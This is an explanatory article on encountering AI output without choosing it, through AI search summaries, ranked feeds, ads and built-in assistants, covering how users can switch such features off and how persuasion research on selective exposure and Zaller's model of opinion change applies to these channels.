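# Unchosen exposure to AI through search summaries, feeds and built-in assistants

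## What unchosen exposure to AI means

Unchosen exposure to AI means encountering content that an AI system wrote or selected, without having asked for it, while doing something else such as searching or scrolling. For example, a woman with a sore knee types "is running bad for your knees" into Google. She chose the question, and she either chose Google or left it as her browser's default search engine. Above the links she finds a few paragraphs answering her question. She did not request them and could not have known whether they would appear. They are an AI search summary, an AI-written answer that a search engine places on its results page. Google calls its version AI Overviews. According to its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, one appears when "our systems determine that generative AI can be especially helpful". Google warns on the same page that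 the answers may contain mistakes.

How much choice she had matters because persuasion experiments usually give participants no choice about what they read. Researchers have long argued over how far the results apply when people choose for themselves.

### Degrees of choice

Exposure to AI can involve three separate choices: whether to use a product, whether to receive AI output in it, and whether to read that output. The woman with the sore knee chose to use Google, but nobody asked her whether she wanted AI output there. She can still choose not to read it and scroll down to the links. Other kinds of exposure leave people with different combinations of these choices.

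| Case | Chose to use the product? | Chose to receive AI output? | Chose to read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot opened on purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI search summary | Yes | No | Partly: it comes first on the page, but she can scroll past |
| Ranked feed | Yes | Only by opening the app at all | Item by item |
| Advertisement | Yes, for some other reason | No | Barely: a glance may be over before any decision |
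| Suggestion in a writing tool | Yes, or an employer did | Usually not | Hardly: it appears where the writer is already looking |

Someone who opens a chatbot and types a question has made every one of these decisions, so that case sits at one end of the scale. Feeds are harder to place. On a social network where a ranking model orders the posts, opening the app and receiving the model's selection are nearly the same act, though the user never asked for any particular post. Advertisements come attached to other content, which can now include an AI summary. Google places some advertisements inside AI Overviews, where the reader asked for neither the summary nor the advertisement. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on search marketing, Google matches these advertisements to the text of the summary as well as to the query, and advertisers can neither target the placement nor refuse it.

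A built-in assistant is an AI feature inside a product that people use for another purpose, such as email, word processing, messaging or shopping. Some of these assistants suggest an ending when a writer is halfway through a sentence. Ignoring the suggestion takes a small effort, because the writer has generally read it before deciding whether to use it.

A feature can also move along the scale. PPC Land recounts that Google's summaries began in May 2023 as an experiment that users had to sign up for, and that a year later Google put them in front of searchers across the United States. The summaries were much the same, but people no longer had to opt in to see them. Exposure can also shift from unchosen to chosen within a single search. A reader on a phone can expand an AI Overview, type a follow-up question and enter AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which keeps the context of the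 original query. Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company had recently joined the two "into one seamless Search experience". Such a conversation is hard to count as either chosen or unchosen exposure, because the user continued it on purpose but it began with a summary she didn't request.

### AI that writes and AI that selects

An AI Overview is new text, assembled through a process that Google calls query fan-out. According to PPC Land, the system runs several related searches instead of only the one the user typed and collects material from the pages it finds. A model from Google's Gemini family then uses that material to write an answer with links to supporting pages. The featured snippet, an older Google feature that can look similar, is a passage someone else wrote, which software selects and copies word for word from one page.

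Feeds mostly work the way the snippet does. The ranking model decides which posts a user sees and in what order, but people wrote most of the posts, even if AI-written ones now circulate too. The model can promote angrier posts or bury political ones, but it can only work with what users have supplied. A model that writes doesn't have this limit, and it also removes the signs readers use to judge a source. The best-known early failure of AI Overviews, a suggestion to use glue to keep the cheese on a pizza, came from an old forum post. Readers could have recognized it as one in a list of links, but in the summary it looked like advice from Google.

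Courts have begun to distinguish between generating text and acting as an intermediary for it. PPC Land reports that on 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich issued a preliminary injunction holding Google directly liable for defamatory text in an AI Overview. The court reasoned that the operator of a system that generates new text is an author, not an intermediary. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that Google could in principle be liable for false summaries, but dismissed the case before it.

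Researchers at Queensland University of Technology describe search engines' gatekeeping as becoming "generative, rather than indexical", meaning that search engines compose answers where they used to point to pages. Their study, summarised in the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI Overview framing the future of search* (2026), examined more than 600 English-language articles about AI Overviews written by Google, technology journalists and search marketers, and found that they largely left out the experience of ordinary users.

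Most real channels involve both selection and writing. A summary depends on which pages were selected first, and an advertisement placed by a model may have been written by a copywriter or by another model. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments. A study that reorders a feed tests selection, while one that rewrites a summary to favour one side and keeps the links fixed tests writing. Results from one kind of study may not transfer to the other.

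### What users can switch off

A default is what a product does until somebody changes it. As of late 2026, the big products differ a good deal in whether they allow that change.

Google describes AI Overviews as a core feature of Search that "cannot be turned off". It offers a filter called Web, which displays only text links, but users select it after searching, when the AI summary may already be on the screen. Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, describes two workarounds. The first is to type "-ai" at the end of every query, which she finds reliable unless the search is itself about AI, though Mint's *Google won’t let you disable AI in Search* cautions that this may not work every time. The second is to add a custom search engine in Chrome's settings so that every search from the address bar opens in the Web filter. This requires no further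 effort, but Corbett lost top news stories, Wikipedia summaries and the use of the address bar as a calculator. An off switch is feasible, since DuckDuckGo and Brave also provide AI answers and, as Mint notes, let users turn them off in the settings.

Gemini in Gmail can be turned off. The fullest instructions are in *How to Turn Off AI Features Everywhere* (2026) from Quick Online Tips, a small how-to site that draws on the companies' help pages where they exist. On a computer, the user opens Gmail's settings, chooses "See all settings", finds "Google Workspace smart features" on the General tab and turns the feature off, which stops Gemini from summarising and drafting across Google's office applications. A separate "Smart features" checkbox on the same tab controls Smart Compose and Smart Reply, which suggest sentence endings and short answers. Clearing it also stops Gmail from sorting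 the inbox into categories, so a user who wants no suggestions has to give up an unrelated feature. On a work or school account, the administrator controls these settings.

According to Quick Online Tips, people with personal Microsoft accounts can turn off Copilot in Word, Excel or PowerPoint by opening File, then Options, then Copilot, and clearing "Enable Copilot". Windows 11 users can also uninstall the separate Copilot app.

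Meta AI in WhatsApp has no full off switch, but its answers mostly come only to people who write to it. DailyAI's *WhatsApp users angry over “optional” Meta AI that can’t be turned off* (2025) reported that when the assistant's button appeared in the app, the company called the feature "entirely optional" even though users could not remove the button. That description is defensible for the answers, but users did not choose the button. El Litoral's *Meta Business Agent en WhatsApp* reported that in late 2026 users still could not disable the assistant completely, though they could delete or archive its chat. A setting called Advanced Chat Privacy keeps the assistant out of a conversation, but it works one chat at a time, and by default anyone in the chat can turn it on or off, according to the digital-rights group EFF. In a group, one member can therefore call in the assistant and the rest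 receive output they did not ask for.

Letting website owners opt out of AI search features does not let readers opt out. Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results* reported that in June 2026 Google announced the test of a setting that lets a site withhold its pages from AI features in search. A newspaper that opts out keeps its articles out of the summaries, but its readers still see summaries that Google composes from other sites.

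In November 2026, Google announced that from early 2027, Search and the Gemini chatbot would both be off for American school pupils' accounts until an administrator turned them on. New York City had already banned student-facing AI up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles had suspended generative AI on school devices for a year. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) explains that no setting would offer Search without AI. "Search and AI are deeply integrated," said Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business. The company maintained that schools were getting "more choice, not less", in a post that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*.

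The Los Angeles school district blocked Google's AI summaries, reportedly with a third-party app (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). WFTV's *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* adds that Fairfax County in Virginia has developed browser plug-ins for the same purpose. Google also has its own Web filter, so engineering seems unlikely to be what keeps it from giving schools an off switch. Tracy Pizzo, a former Google employee, has suggested that the obstacle is legal. Publishers sued Google on the theory that AI Overviews are a separate product from Search, and a judge disagreed. In her view, an off switch for schools would give the publishers evidence. The antitrust experts NPR consulted for *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) were not entirely convinced but did not rule it out.

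The pupils in these districts have less choice than the woman with the sore knee. They use the laptop and often the search engine that the school provides, so someone else largely decides whether they use the product at all.

### What a persuasion experiment measures

A randomized experiment can test whether AI summaries change minds. The researcher randomly assigns some participants to see a message, such as an AI summary, and others, the control group, to see nothing or something neutral, then asks everyone the same questions. With enough participants, the groups should be much alike in everything except the message, so the message caused any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce. Comparing people who read AI summaries with people who skip them would not settle the question, because the readers may have been more trusting or more hurried to begin with.

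Studies use different questions and scales, so researchers often convert the difference into a common unit, an effect size. A frequent choice is Cohen's d:

d = (average of the group that saw the message − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose participants rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, the control group averages 50, the group that saw the message averages 54, and the standard deviation is 20. Then d is the 4-point difference divided by 20, or 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message rates the policy higher than about 58 per cent of the control group, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect. By a common convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't take into account how many people a message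 reaches or how long the change lasts.

A study's setting matters as much as its result. Some researchers build a mock interface, which imitates a real product page and lets them control everything on it. Others run a field experiment, which randomizes what people see in the real product in their ordinary lives. In an audit, researchers send queries to a product and score what comes back. Because an audit has no participants, it can show that a summary was wrong but not that anyone believed it.

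Most laboratory work on persuasion uses forced exposure, in which participants are assigned a message and cannot pick another, although they consent to the study and can leave. In daily life, people choose which messages to receive and which to avoid, which is called selective exposure. Researchers therefore usually apply a selective-exposure discount, reducing the laboratory effect to account for people who would never have met the message. This seems sensible for chatbots, because a volunteer told to discuss immigration with one for ten minutes might never have started that conversation at home.

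By contrast, someone else decided to show the woman with the sore knee a summary, much as an experimenter decides which message to show a participant. Do laboratory studies that assign the message therefore describe search summaries, feeds, advertisements and writing suggestions better than they describe chatbot use?

An AI search summary may not fully count as unchosen exposure, for two reasons. The user can scroll past it without reading, so any estimate of its effect needs a separate reduction, the attention discount. She also chose the question, and a summary about abortion or a tax plan reaches only people who search for those subjects, so search still selects partly by interest even when the user didn't request the AI output. An advertisement or a post in a feed can reach someone with no interest in the subject, so the answer could well differ by channel.

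## Why free choice shrinks laboratory effects, and when it does not

The argument that laboratory experiments overstate the influence of media comes mostly from research on television news. The political scientists Arceneaux and Johnson (2013) make the fullest case for it in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?*, arguing that the strong effects found in earlier experiments do not carry over to homes with a wide choice of programmes. They recount that the average American household had about six channels in the 1970s, and many people watched the evening news because little else was on. By the end of 2010, the average home had more than 130 channels. An experiment that seats everyone in front of a news programme therefore resembles the viewing conditions of the 1970s.

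Experimenters knew of this limitation. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder, whose work in the 1980s revived the study of news effects, wrote in 1987 that their results showed what television news could do to different sorts of people "should those people be tuning in with roughly equal attention". That condition requires people both to tune in and to pay attention, but the debate about choice has mostly been about tuning in.

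Arceneaux and Johnson give two reasons why choice weakens the effect of news. The first is dilution, since the news reaches fewer people when those who prefer entertainment can watch that instead. In a week of January 2012, the top partisan talk shows on American cable each drew between 0.8 and 3.4 million viewers, while about 130 million Americans vote in national elections. The second is that the remaining viewers are harder to persuade. News-seekers, the people who pick the news when they have a choice, tend to have firm opinions and to know the arguments already. Arceneaux and Johnson conclude that partisan news would most easily sway entertainment-seekers, whose opinions are weaker, but that these people are also the most likely to avoid it.

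If that is right, reducing a laboratory effect in proportion to the size of the real audience still leaves it too large, because the average viewer at home is harder to persuade than the average laboratory participant.

Some evidence for dilution comes from outside the laboratory. *Exposure to partisan news is not associated with polarization, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) reports that Magdalena Wojcieszak and colleagues found that politics and partisan news made up a minuscule part of what people consumed online, and that visiting partisan news sites did not make people more polarized. But people had chosen to visit most of these sites, so the finding is little evidence about content that reaches people without their choosing it.

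### Adding a group that chooses

A forced-exposure experiment randomly assigns people to see a message or to a control condition. It cannot show whether people who would seek out the message respond differently from those who would avoid it, because participants never reveal which they are. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed adding a third randomly assigned group whose members choose between the two conditions.

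Suppose the message is a political advertisement. Random assignment gives all three groups roughly the same mix of people who would choose the advertisement and people who would decline it. The free-choice group then differs from the control group in only one way, which is that the choosers in it saw the advertisement. Any gap between the two averages must come from them, and dividing the gap by their share gives the effect on each chooser:

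effect on choosers = (average of free-choice group − average of control group) ÷ share who chose the advertisement

The same reasoning works for avoiders. They saw the advertisement in the assigned group and did not see it in the free-choice group:

effect on avoiders = (average of assigned group − average of free-choice group) ÷ share who declined the advertisement

In an invented example, the control group averages 50 on a 100-point scale, the free-choice group 50.4 and the assigned group 54.4, and 20 per cent of the free-choice group choose the advertisement. The effect on choosers is 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2 points. The effect on avoiders is 4 ÷ 0.8, or 5 points. A standard experiment would have found only the overall effect of 4.4 points. The calculation assumes that an advertisement affects a person equally whether she chose it or was assigned it.

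Gaines and Kuklinski applied the design to attack advertisements, but its estimates can be very noisy. The documentation for Thomas Leeper's software for the design, *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, uses their data on how warmly Republicans rated Barack Obama. The treatment lowered the rating by 5.6 points on average, by 9.5 among people who would choose it and by 3.4 among people who would not. The standard errors, which measure how far chance alone could shift an estimate, were 5.1, 13.1 and 7.1, so none of the three effects is distinguishable from zero. Dividing by a small share magnifies chance variation along with the effect, and the three estimates imply that only about 35 per cent of these Republicans chose the treatment. The estimated effect was larger among choosers than avoiders, the reverse of what Arceneaux and Johnson would expect, but the errors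 are too large for the example to be evidence for or against them.

### Handing viewers a remote control

Arceneaux and Johnson ran 11 experiments with nearly 1,700 participants. In some, they randomly assigned participants to watch either partisan news or an entertainment show, and let another group switch among all the programmes with a remote control.

In *Partisan Media Are Not Destroying America*, Arceneaux describes one of these experiments, on the 2010 American health care debate. Liberals and conservatives who had to watch partisan news ended up further apart than those who watched entertainment, on questions such as whether the law should require people to buy insurance. This happened whether the programme took their side or the other. People who had the remote control were much less polarized, even with only four programmes to choose from. Pooling their studies, Arceneaux and Johnson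 found that choice "blunts, rather than erases" the effects of partisan news.

The remote-control design cannot show why the effect shrank. Participants may have watched less news, or the ones who kept watching may have been harder to persuade. Arceneaux and Johnson therefore used another design, borrowed from drug trials. They first asked people what they would like to watch, then assigned them a programme regardless of the answer. In a study about raising taxes on top earners, partisan news polarized people who preferred entertainment more than it polarized those who preferred news. Among those who preferred news, a programme from their own side had almost no effect, though one from the opposing side still had some.

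That last result matters because news-seekers usually watch like-minded programmes. Partisan news would then have little effect on its regular audience, but it could have more effect on people who never asked for it. Arceneaux and Johnson call these people the inadvertent audience. They argue that choice has shrunk this audience, though people can still end up in it, for example when a dentist's waiting room has the television on.

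### Measuring effects on people who would have avoided the message

The Gaines and Kuklinski calculation works when people have two options. With three, a researcher who sees someone decline Fox News doesn't know which of the other two that person would have chosen. de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, solved this by asking everyone at the start which option they preferred. They called the method the Preference-Incorporating Choice and Assignment design and used it in an online survey of 7,298 Americans.

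Early in the survey, respondents said whether they would choose to read Fox News (a conservative channel), MSNBC (a liberal one) or the Food Network. They then answered unrelated questions and did distraction tasks, so that their stated preference would not be fresh in their minds. The researchers then split them at random. Half had to read an article from a randomly selected source, and half could choose among the three.

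The political articles were about legalizing marijuana. The researchers edited real stories so that the Fox and MSNBC versions were nearly identical, except that one opposed legalization and the other supported it. The Food Network articles covered subjects such as saving money on groceries. Everyone then answered ten questions about marijuana and drugs, which the researchers combined into an index from 0 (most permissive) to 1 (most opposed).

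The researchers measured the effect on avoiders by comparing people in the forced half who had said they would pick the Food Network. These people had been randomly assigned to read Fox or MSNBC, so any difference between the two groups beyond chance was the effect of the articles on people who would have read neither. The researchers repeated the comparison for people who preferred Fox and for people who preferred MSNBC.

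Among people who preferred the Food Network, reading a Fox article instead of an MSNBC one moved opinion by 0.04 in the conservative direction. The shift was 0.035 among those who preferred Fox, and 0.018, not statistically significant, among those who preferred MSNBC. People who freely chose and read Fox differed from people who freely chose and read MSNBC by 0.16. The shift in the Food Network group was about a quarter of that gap on the rounded figures, though the paper describes it as about a third in one place and close to half in another.

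These results are good evidence that a message can affect avoiders when it reaches them, but weaker evidence that it affects them more than seekers, since 0.04 and 0.035 are practically the same.

The estimates also depend on people choosing what they said they would choose. In the free-choice half, between 16 and 19 per cent picked something other than their stated preference. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues calculated that the true effect on avoiders could be zero if the average opinions of people who *say* they prefer entertainment and people who actually choose it differ by as little as 0.02 on the index. Allowing for sampling error, a difference of 0.01 is enough. They judged the findings robust to reasonable violations of the assumption but not to large ones. *Media Measurement Matters*, a follow-up by Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, combined a survey experiment with web-browsing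 records to compare the preferences people state with what they actually read.

The options a researcher offers also partly determine who counts as an avoider, since a person who picks a food article over Fox may well pick Fox over a blank screen. In the free-choice half, only 30 per cent read the food article. When the researchers offered several kinds of entertainment in pretests, such a large majority picked entertainment that the full study would have been too expensive. Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, shows that changing the appeal of the alternative can change the measured effects on seekers and avoiders, and in some hypothetical cases reverse which group moves more.

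The two research teams also got different results for opposing messages. In Arceneaux and Johnson's experiments, news from the other side hardened people's views. In the 2019 study, it moved people towards the message, and swapping the articles between Fox and MSNBC readers would have narrowed the gap between the two groups by about a third. The topic could explain the difference, since the 2019 team chose marijuana partly because politicians in both parties were divided over it, whereas health care in 2010 was a bitter partisan fight. But the 2019 team reports broadly similar results for fracking, charter schools and military strikes on Islamic State, so the topic is probably not the whole explanation.

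Labels might also matter. Arceneaux and Johnson cite an experiment by Baum and Gussin in which people read the same news transcript under different channel names. Readers saw a liberal bias under CNN's name and a conservative bias under Fox's. An AI search summary has no party label to put readers on guard, so they might be less likely to resist a slanted one, though none of these experiments tested that.

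Persuading the Enemy ends by pointing out that if people who prefer entertainment are persuadable but seldom choose political news, anyone wanting to persuade them has an incentive to use channels that don't depend on the reader's choice. These include social network feeds and native advertisements, which are styled like the content around them.

### From a laboratory effect to a population effect

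A short formula shows how much an unchosen channel could change. Divide the population into groups, such as seekers and avoiders, and add up each group's contribution:

population effect = sum over groups of (share of population × probability of exposure × probability of reading × effect if read)

The probability of reading applies only to people who have the message in front of them. A standard forced-exposure experiment in effect sets the probabilities of encountering the message and of reading it to 1. Replacing the probability of encountering it with a realistic figure for each group gives the selective-exposure discount, and doing the same for the probability of reading gives the attention discount.

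In the invented advertisement example from earlier, seekers are 20 per cent of the population and the effect on them is 2 points, while avoiders are 80 per cent and the effect on them is 5 points. Suppose that in a chosen channel, such as a cable programme, half the seekers but only 2 per cent of the avoiders tune in, and everyone who tunes in pays attention. In an unchosen channel, suppose the message appears in front of 60 per cent of each group, and 30 per cent of those who see it appear read it.

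| Setting | Seekers' contribution | Avoiders' contribution | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: everyone sees and reads it | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | 4.4 points |
| Chosen channel | 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.08 | 0.28 points |
| Unchosen channel | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.07 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.72 | 0.79 points |

The laboratory figure of 4.4 points is almost 16 times too high for the chosen channel, mostly because only 11.6 per cent of the population sees the message. That alone would reduce the effect across the population to 0.51 points. The effect falls further, to 0.28 points, because seekers, who are harder to persuade, make up 86 per cent of this audience but only a fifth of the population.

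In the unchosen channel, the readers are the same mix of people as the population, so the average effect on a reader is 4.4 points, as in the laboratory. The effect across the population is smaller only because 18 per cent of people read the message. Unchosen delivery removes the loss from avoidance, but inattention still cuts the effect here by 70 per cent, on top of the loss from people who never see the message.

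So the laboratory figure is still more than five times the effect of the unchosen channel, even though that channel has nearly three times the effect of the chosen one. The comparison between the channels also depends on the reading rate, which needs to be measured for AI summaries. If fewer than about 11 per cent of the people shown the message read it, the unchosen channel would have less effect than the chosen one.

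The large difference between seekers and avoiders in this example also increases the unchosen channel's advantage. The 2019 study found a much smaller difference between people who preferred entertainment and people who preferred Fox. If both groups moved by 4.4 points, the unchosen channel would have only about one and a half times the total effect of the chosen one, entirely because more people would read the message.

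The formula gives an average shift, which can hide opposite shifts in different groups. Arceneaux and Johnson's results suggest that partisan news can push liberals to the left and conservatives to the right. If a message moved equal numbers of each by two points in this way, the average shift would be zero even though the country had become more divided. The formula also describes one message at one time, so it leaves out the effects of repetition.

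### Where people still select

The unchosen channel in the example reaches seekers and avoiders equally, but real channels often don't, because people's earlier choices affect what they see.

In search, the earlier choice is the query. Arceneaux and Johnson distinguish between choosing news that favours one's own side and choosing whether to follow the news at all, and the distinction is useful here. People who write a query choose the subject, but they don't usually choose which side the answer will take unless they word the query to suggest one ("why running ruins your knees") and the summary follows that wording.

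For a political subject, selection by topic could be enough to shrink the effect again. Suppose 60 per cent of seekers look up a tax plan and get a summary, but only 10 per cent of avoiders do. If 30 per cent of those who get the summary in each group read it, the population effect falls from 0.79 points to 0.19, which is lower than in the chosen channel. Researchers may therefore need to apply much of the discount they use for cable news to summaries about tax policy. The split between seekers and avoiders probably matters less for health, because people with sore knees have a reason to search whether or not they enjoy reading about medicine.

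People also choose their products, and this selection may work in the other direction. Someone who distrusts AI answers can move to a search engine that lets her turn them off, whatever her interest in the subject, and she may be among the people a summary was least likely to persuade. The television argument depends on persuadable people leaving. If sceptics leave instead, fewer people are exposed but the average effect on the remaining readers rises, so laboratory estimates should need only a small reduction to account for avoidance. The experiments on partisan news do not test this, because they sorted people by their taste in programmes and not by their trust in AI.

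On social networks, the accounts a user follows limit what a ranking model can show her. If she follows only football clubs and cooks, the model has little political material to rank, though a feed may also add posts from accounts she doesn't follow. Advertisements probably depend least on what she has asked to see, but advertisers may target people who are already interested in the subject.

Skipping is also a form of selection, and it reduces the overall effect more when the people who skip are the ones a message could have moved. In the example, seekers and avoiders read at the same rate, as if everyone skipped at random. But people who dislike political messages may have learned to scroll past them. Suppose seekers read 60 per cent of the messages that appear and avoiders only 5 per cent. Overall reading falls from 30 per cent to 16, roughly half, but the population effect falls by two-thirds,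 to 0.26 points. If everyone had read at 16 per cent, the effect would have been 0.42 points.

Researchers can't assume that they are, however. Srinivasan points out that viewers can tune out even an advertisement they cannot skip. In September 2025, Srinivasan recruited 883 Americans online to measure how unwilling people were to watch an advertisement and whether watching one influenced the more unwilling people more. Participants said how much they would need to be paid to watch a one-minute advertisement. The survey then drew a wage at random, and anyone whose price was low enough was paid that wage to watch an advertisement. The named price did not affect the wage, so exaggerating it could only make a participant miss an offer worth taking. People who named higher prices also tended to say that they skipped advertisements more often, though the relationship was modest.

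The 823 people who agreed then saw one of three messages, chosen at random: an advertisement for gun control from the group Sandy Hook Promise, one against it from the National Rifle Association (NRA), or an announcement about texting while driving. The NRA advertisement reduced support for gun control by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect was largely the same for willing and unwilling viewers. The advertisement for gun control had no clear effect, on average, on viewers' support or on how important they considered the issue. But among the third of participants most willing to watch, it moved gun laws up by 0.33 places in a ranking of five issues.

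In that case only the seekers responded, the opposite of the pattern for partisan news. The result is far from certain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.66 and the most determined avoiders dropped out because they wanted more than the wage offered. Still, it is a reason to estimate the effect separately for each kind of message. If avoiders respond no more than seekers do, habitual skipping reduces the population effect only by reducing the number of readers.

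Participants also had to answer questions about the advertisement correctly to be paid, so the experiment measured the advertisement's effect on people who had watched it with some care. The formula doesn't account for people who glance at an AI summary on the way to the links, neither reading it carefully nor skipping it. Multiplying by the share who read would be right if a glance had no effect, but would understate the influence of summaries if a half-read message can persuade, as some models of political attention predict.

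## Whether inattentive audiences are easier to persuade

Arceneaux and Johnson expected partisan news to sway most easily the people who avoid it. This resembles an older idea about voters, that those who follow public affairs least will change their minds most, provided a message reaches them. Attention here means a lasting habit of following politics, not how closely someone reads a particular message. Someone who never reads the news may still study an AI summary carefully the night before an election.

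The idea that inattentive people are easier to persuade grew out of election surveys. In "Information Flow and the Stability of Partisan Attitudes" (1962), the political scientist Philip Converse pointed out that surveys frequently found that people who switched sides between elections tended to know less about the candidates and the issues than people who didn't. This was puzzling because if people change their votes because they hear new arguments, the best-informed voters should switch most often.

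According to Zaller's *Bringing Converse Back In* (1990), Converse argued that hearing a message and resisting it both depend on attention, so moderately sophisticated voters are sometimes the easiest to persuade. They follow a campaign closely enough to hear its messages but don't know enough to resist them. The least attentive voters may know even less, but they hear very little of the campaign.

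### Receiving a message and accepting it

John Zaller, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, turned this into a general theory in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Its core is a multiplication:

probability of opinion change = probability of receiving a message × probability of accepting it

*John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout on the theory, defines receiving a message as being exposed to it and understanding it, so having it on the screen isn't enough. People who are engaged with an issue receive more messages about it. They are also more selective about which ones they accept, because a person will reject an argument that conflicts with her values only if she knows enough to see the conflict. For example, a trade union supporter who knows that "right-to-work" laws weaken unions will discount an argument for such a law, while one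 who has never heard the phrase may think it sounds fair.

Suppose a message conflicts with the values of everyone in a population. Of those who receive it, 80 per cent of the least attentive accept it, compared with 50 per cent of the moderately attentive and 20 per cent of the most attentive. The table multiplies these invented figures by the share of each group that receives the message in three settings.

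| Attention to politics | Newspaper article | Automatic delivery, nearly everyone reads | Automatic delivery, many skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% × 80% = 8% | 90% × 80% = 72% | 25% × 80% = 20% |
| Middling | 50% × 50% = 25% | 90% × 50% = 45% | 60% × 50% = 30% |
| High | 90% × 20% = 18% | 90% × 20% = 18% | 90% × 20% = 18% |

No single message persuades this many people, but the pattern matters more than the size of the numbers. Finding and reading a newspaper article takes effort, so few inattentive people see it, and opinion change peaks in the moderately attentive group, as Converse argued. When the message arrives automatically and nearly everyone reads it, the groups differ only in how readily they accept it, so the least attentive people change their opinions most.

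The last column is probably closer to an AI search summary, which users can scroll past. If the least attentive group takes in only a quarter of what it is shown, the middle group is again the most persuaded. With the other figures unchanged, the least attentive would have to read more than 37.5 per cent of the messages they are shown to become the most persuaded group. So automatic delivery isn't enough to make inattentive people the most affected.

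Zaller's theory also gives a reason why a message, once accepted, should move inattentive people further. In *Basic processes of "attitude change"* (1992), a chapter of the book, Zaller treats attitude change as a shift in the balance of considerations, the reasons for and against something that a person has in mind. He did not think most people have a settled opinion for a message to replace. Wikisum's *The nature and origins of mass opinion*, student notes on the book, compares the mind to a bucket. When a pollster asks a question, the person reaches in, takes a few considerations, mostly from near the top, and answers with their average. The notes give the chance of a liberal answer as L ÷ (L + C), where L and C are the numbers of liberal and conservative considerations in the bucket.

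Someone who holds two liberal and two conservative considerations has a 50 per cent chance of giving the liberal answer. If she accepts one more liberal consideration, her chance rises to 60 per cent (three in five). A political enthusiast who holds ten of each and accepts the same consideration rises only to about 52 per cent (11 in 21). Experiments that question people straight after they read something should also be treated with care, because the newest consideration is then the one that comes to mind most easily.

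This assumes that attentive people can tell what to resist. According to the Wikisum notes, Zaller thought the most aware people were the most open to influence when a message gave them no partisan reason to object, as in the early stages of a primary campaign, or when they had little access to opposing information, as early in the Vietnam War. A slanted AI summary with no party label might have a similar effect. If every group in the table accepted the message at the 80 per cent rate, 72 per cent of each group would change their minds when nearly everyone reads it. When many people skip it, the figures would be 20, 48 and 72 per cent, from the least to the most attentive group.

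### Audiences with little else to watch

Before cable, American television delivered news almost automatically. Princeton University's *Book reveals media choice hurts political participation* (2007), about research by the political scientist Markus Prior, reports that almost half of Americans watched one of the three network newscasts on a typical weekday evening between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s. Many had little interest in the news but usually left the set on, and they occasionally learned something about politics even with the news in the background.

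The audience for network news shrank as cable spread. By 2005, according to Prior's *Post-Broadcast Democracy*, fewer than a fifth of households typically watched a network newscast. Prior argues that the greater choice of programs widened the gap in political involvement between people who like news and people who prefer entertainment.

This history is good evidence that unchosen news can inform people who would not look for it. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because a viewer can learn a senator's name and what he voted for without changing their opinion of him.

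People now come across news on social media while looking for something else, which researchers call incidental exposure. *Reconciling Passive and Motivated Learning* argues that even when people have plenty of choice, how much they learn about politics depends on both how much they want to know and what the media around them offer. If so, a feed that carries a lot of news could inform people who never seek it out.

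But a feed can adapt to each user, whereas the evening news showed everyone the same bulletin, whether or not they had paid attention the night before. A ranking model that orders posts by a user's past behaviour may show less political news to someone who habitually scrolls past it, even if she never decided to avoid politics. The feed would then bring back, among inattentive people, some of the selective exposure that automatic delivery seemed to remove.

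A search summary appears in response to a user's query, so even someone who ignores politics all year gets one when she looks up a ballot measure the night before voting. For those few minutes she may be much like Converse's middling voter, interested enough to read the answer but without the background to notice a slant in it. If so, search could deliver messages to inattentive people when they are most likely to read them.

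Other people who search will be hard to persuade. Zaller revisited his book two decades later in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) and gave more weight to what Converse called issue publics, groups with strong opinions about one narrow issue. A farmer who looks up a change to water rights may know the arguments better than most political journalists, even if he knows little about politics otherwise. A study that sorts searchers by their general interest in politics would therefore put him in the wrong group.

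### Does knowledge protect people?

The claim that inattentive people are easier to persuade depends on the second half of Zaller's formula, the probability of acceptance. Some studies of election campaigns find the largest effects among the least aware voters, some find them among more aware voters, and others find about the same effects at all levels of awareness.

Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested both halves of Zaller's account on the Canadian election of 1988, which the parties fought mainly over a free trade agreement with the United States. Interviewers had questioned 3,609 voters, about 80 on each of the campaign's 47 days. Dobrzynska and Blais counted voters as having received the parties' messages if they could say which parties and leaders wanted closer ties with the United States. Among the most politically aware third, 65 per cent could, compared with 30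 per cent of the least aware third. Zaller's account of reception predicts such a gap, but the gap did not widen during the campaign as the researchers had expected.

The results for acceptance supported the theory much less. Among voters who had received the messages, the more aware were no better at matching their opinion of the agreement to their existing values. Voters who leaned against free trade became much more opposed to the agreement over the campaign, whatever their awareness. Dobrzynska and Blais estimate that the probability of opposing it rose by 0.59 among the least aware of these voters and by 0.43 among the most aware, and they treat these increases as similar in size.

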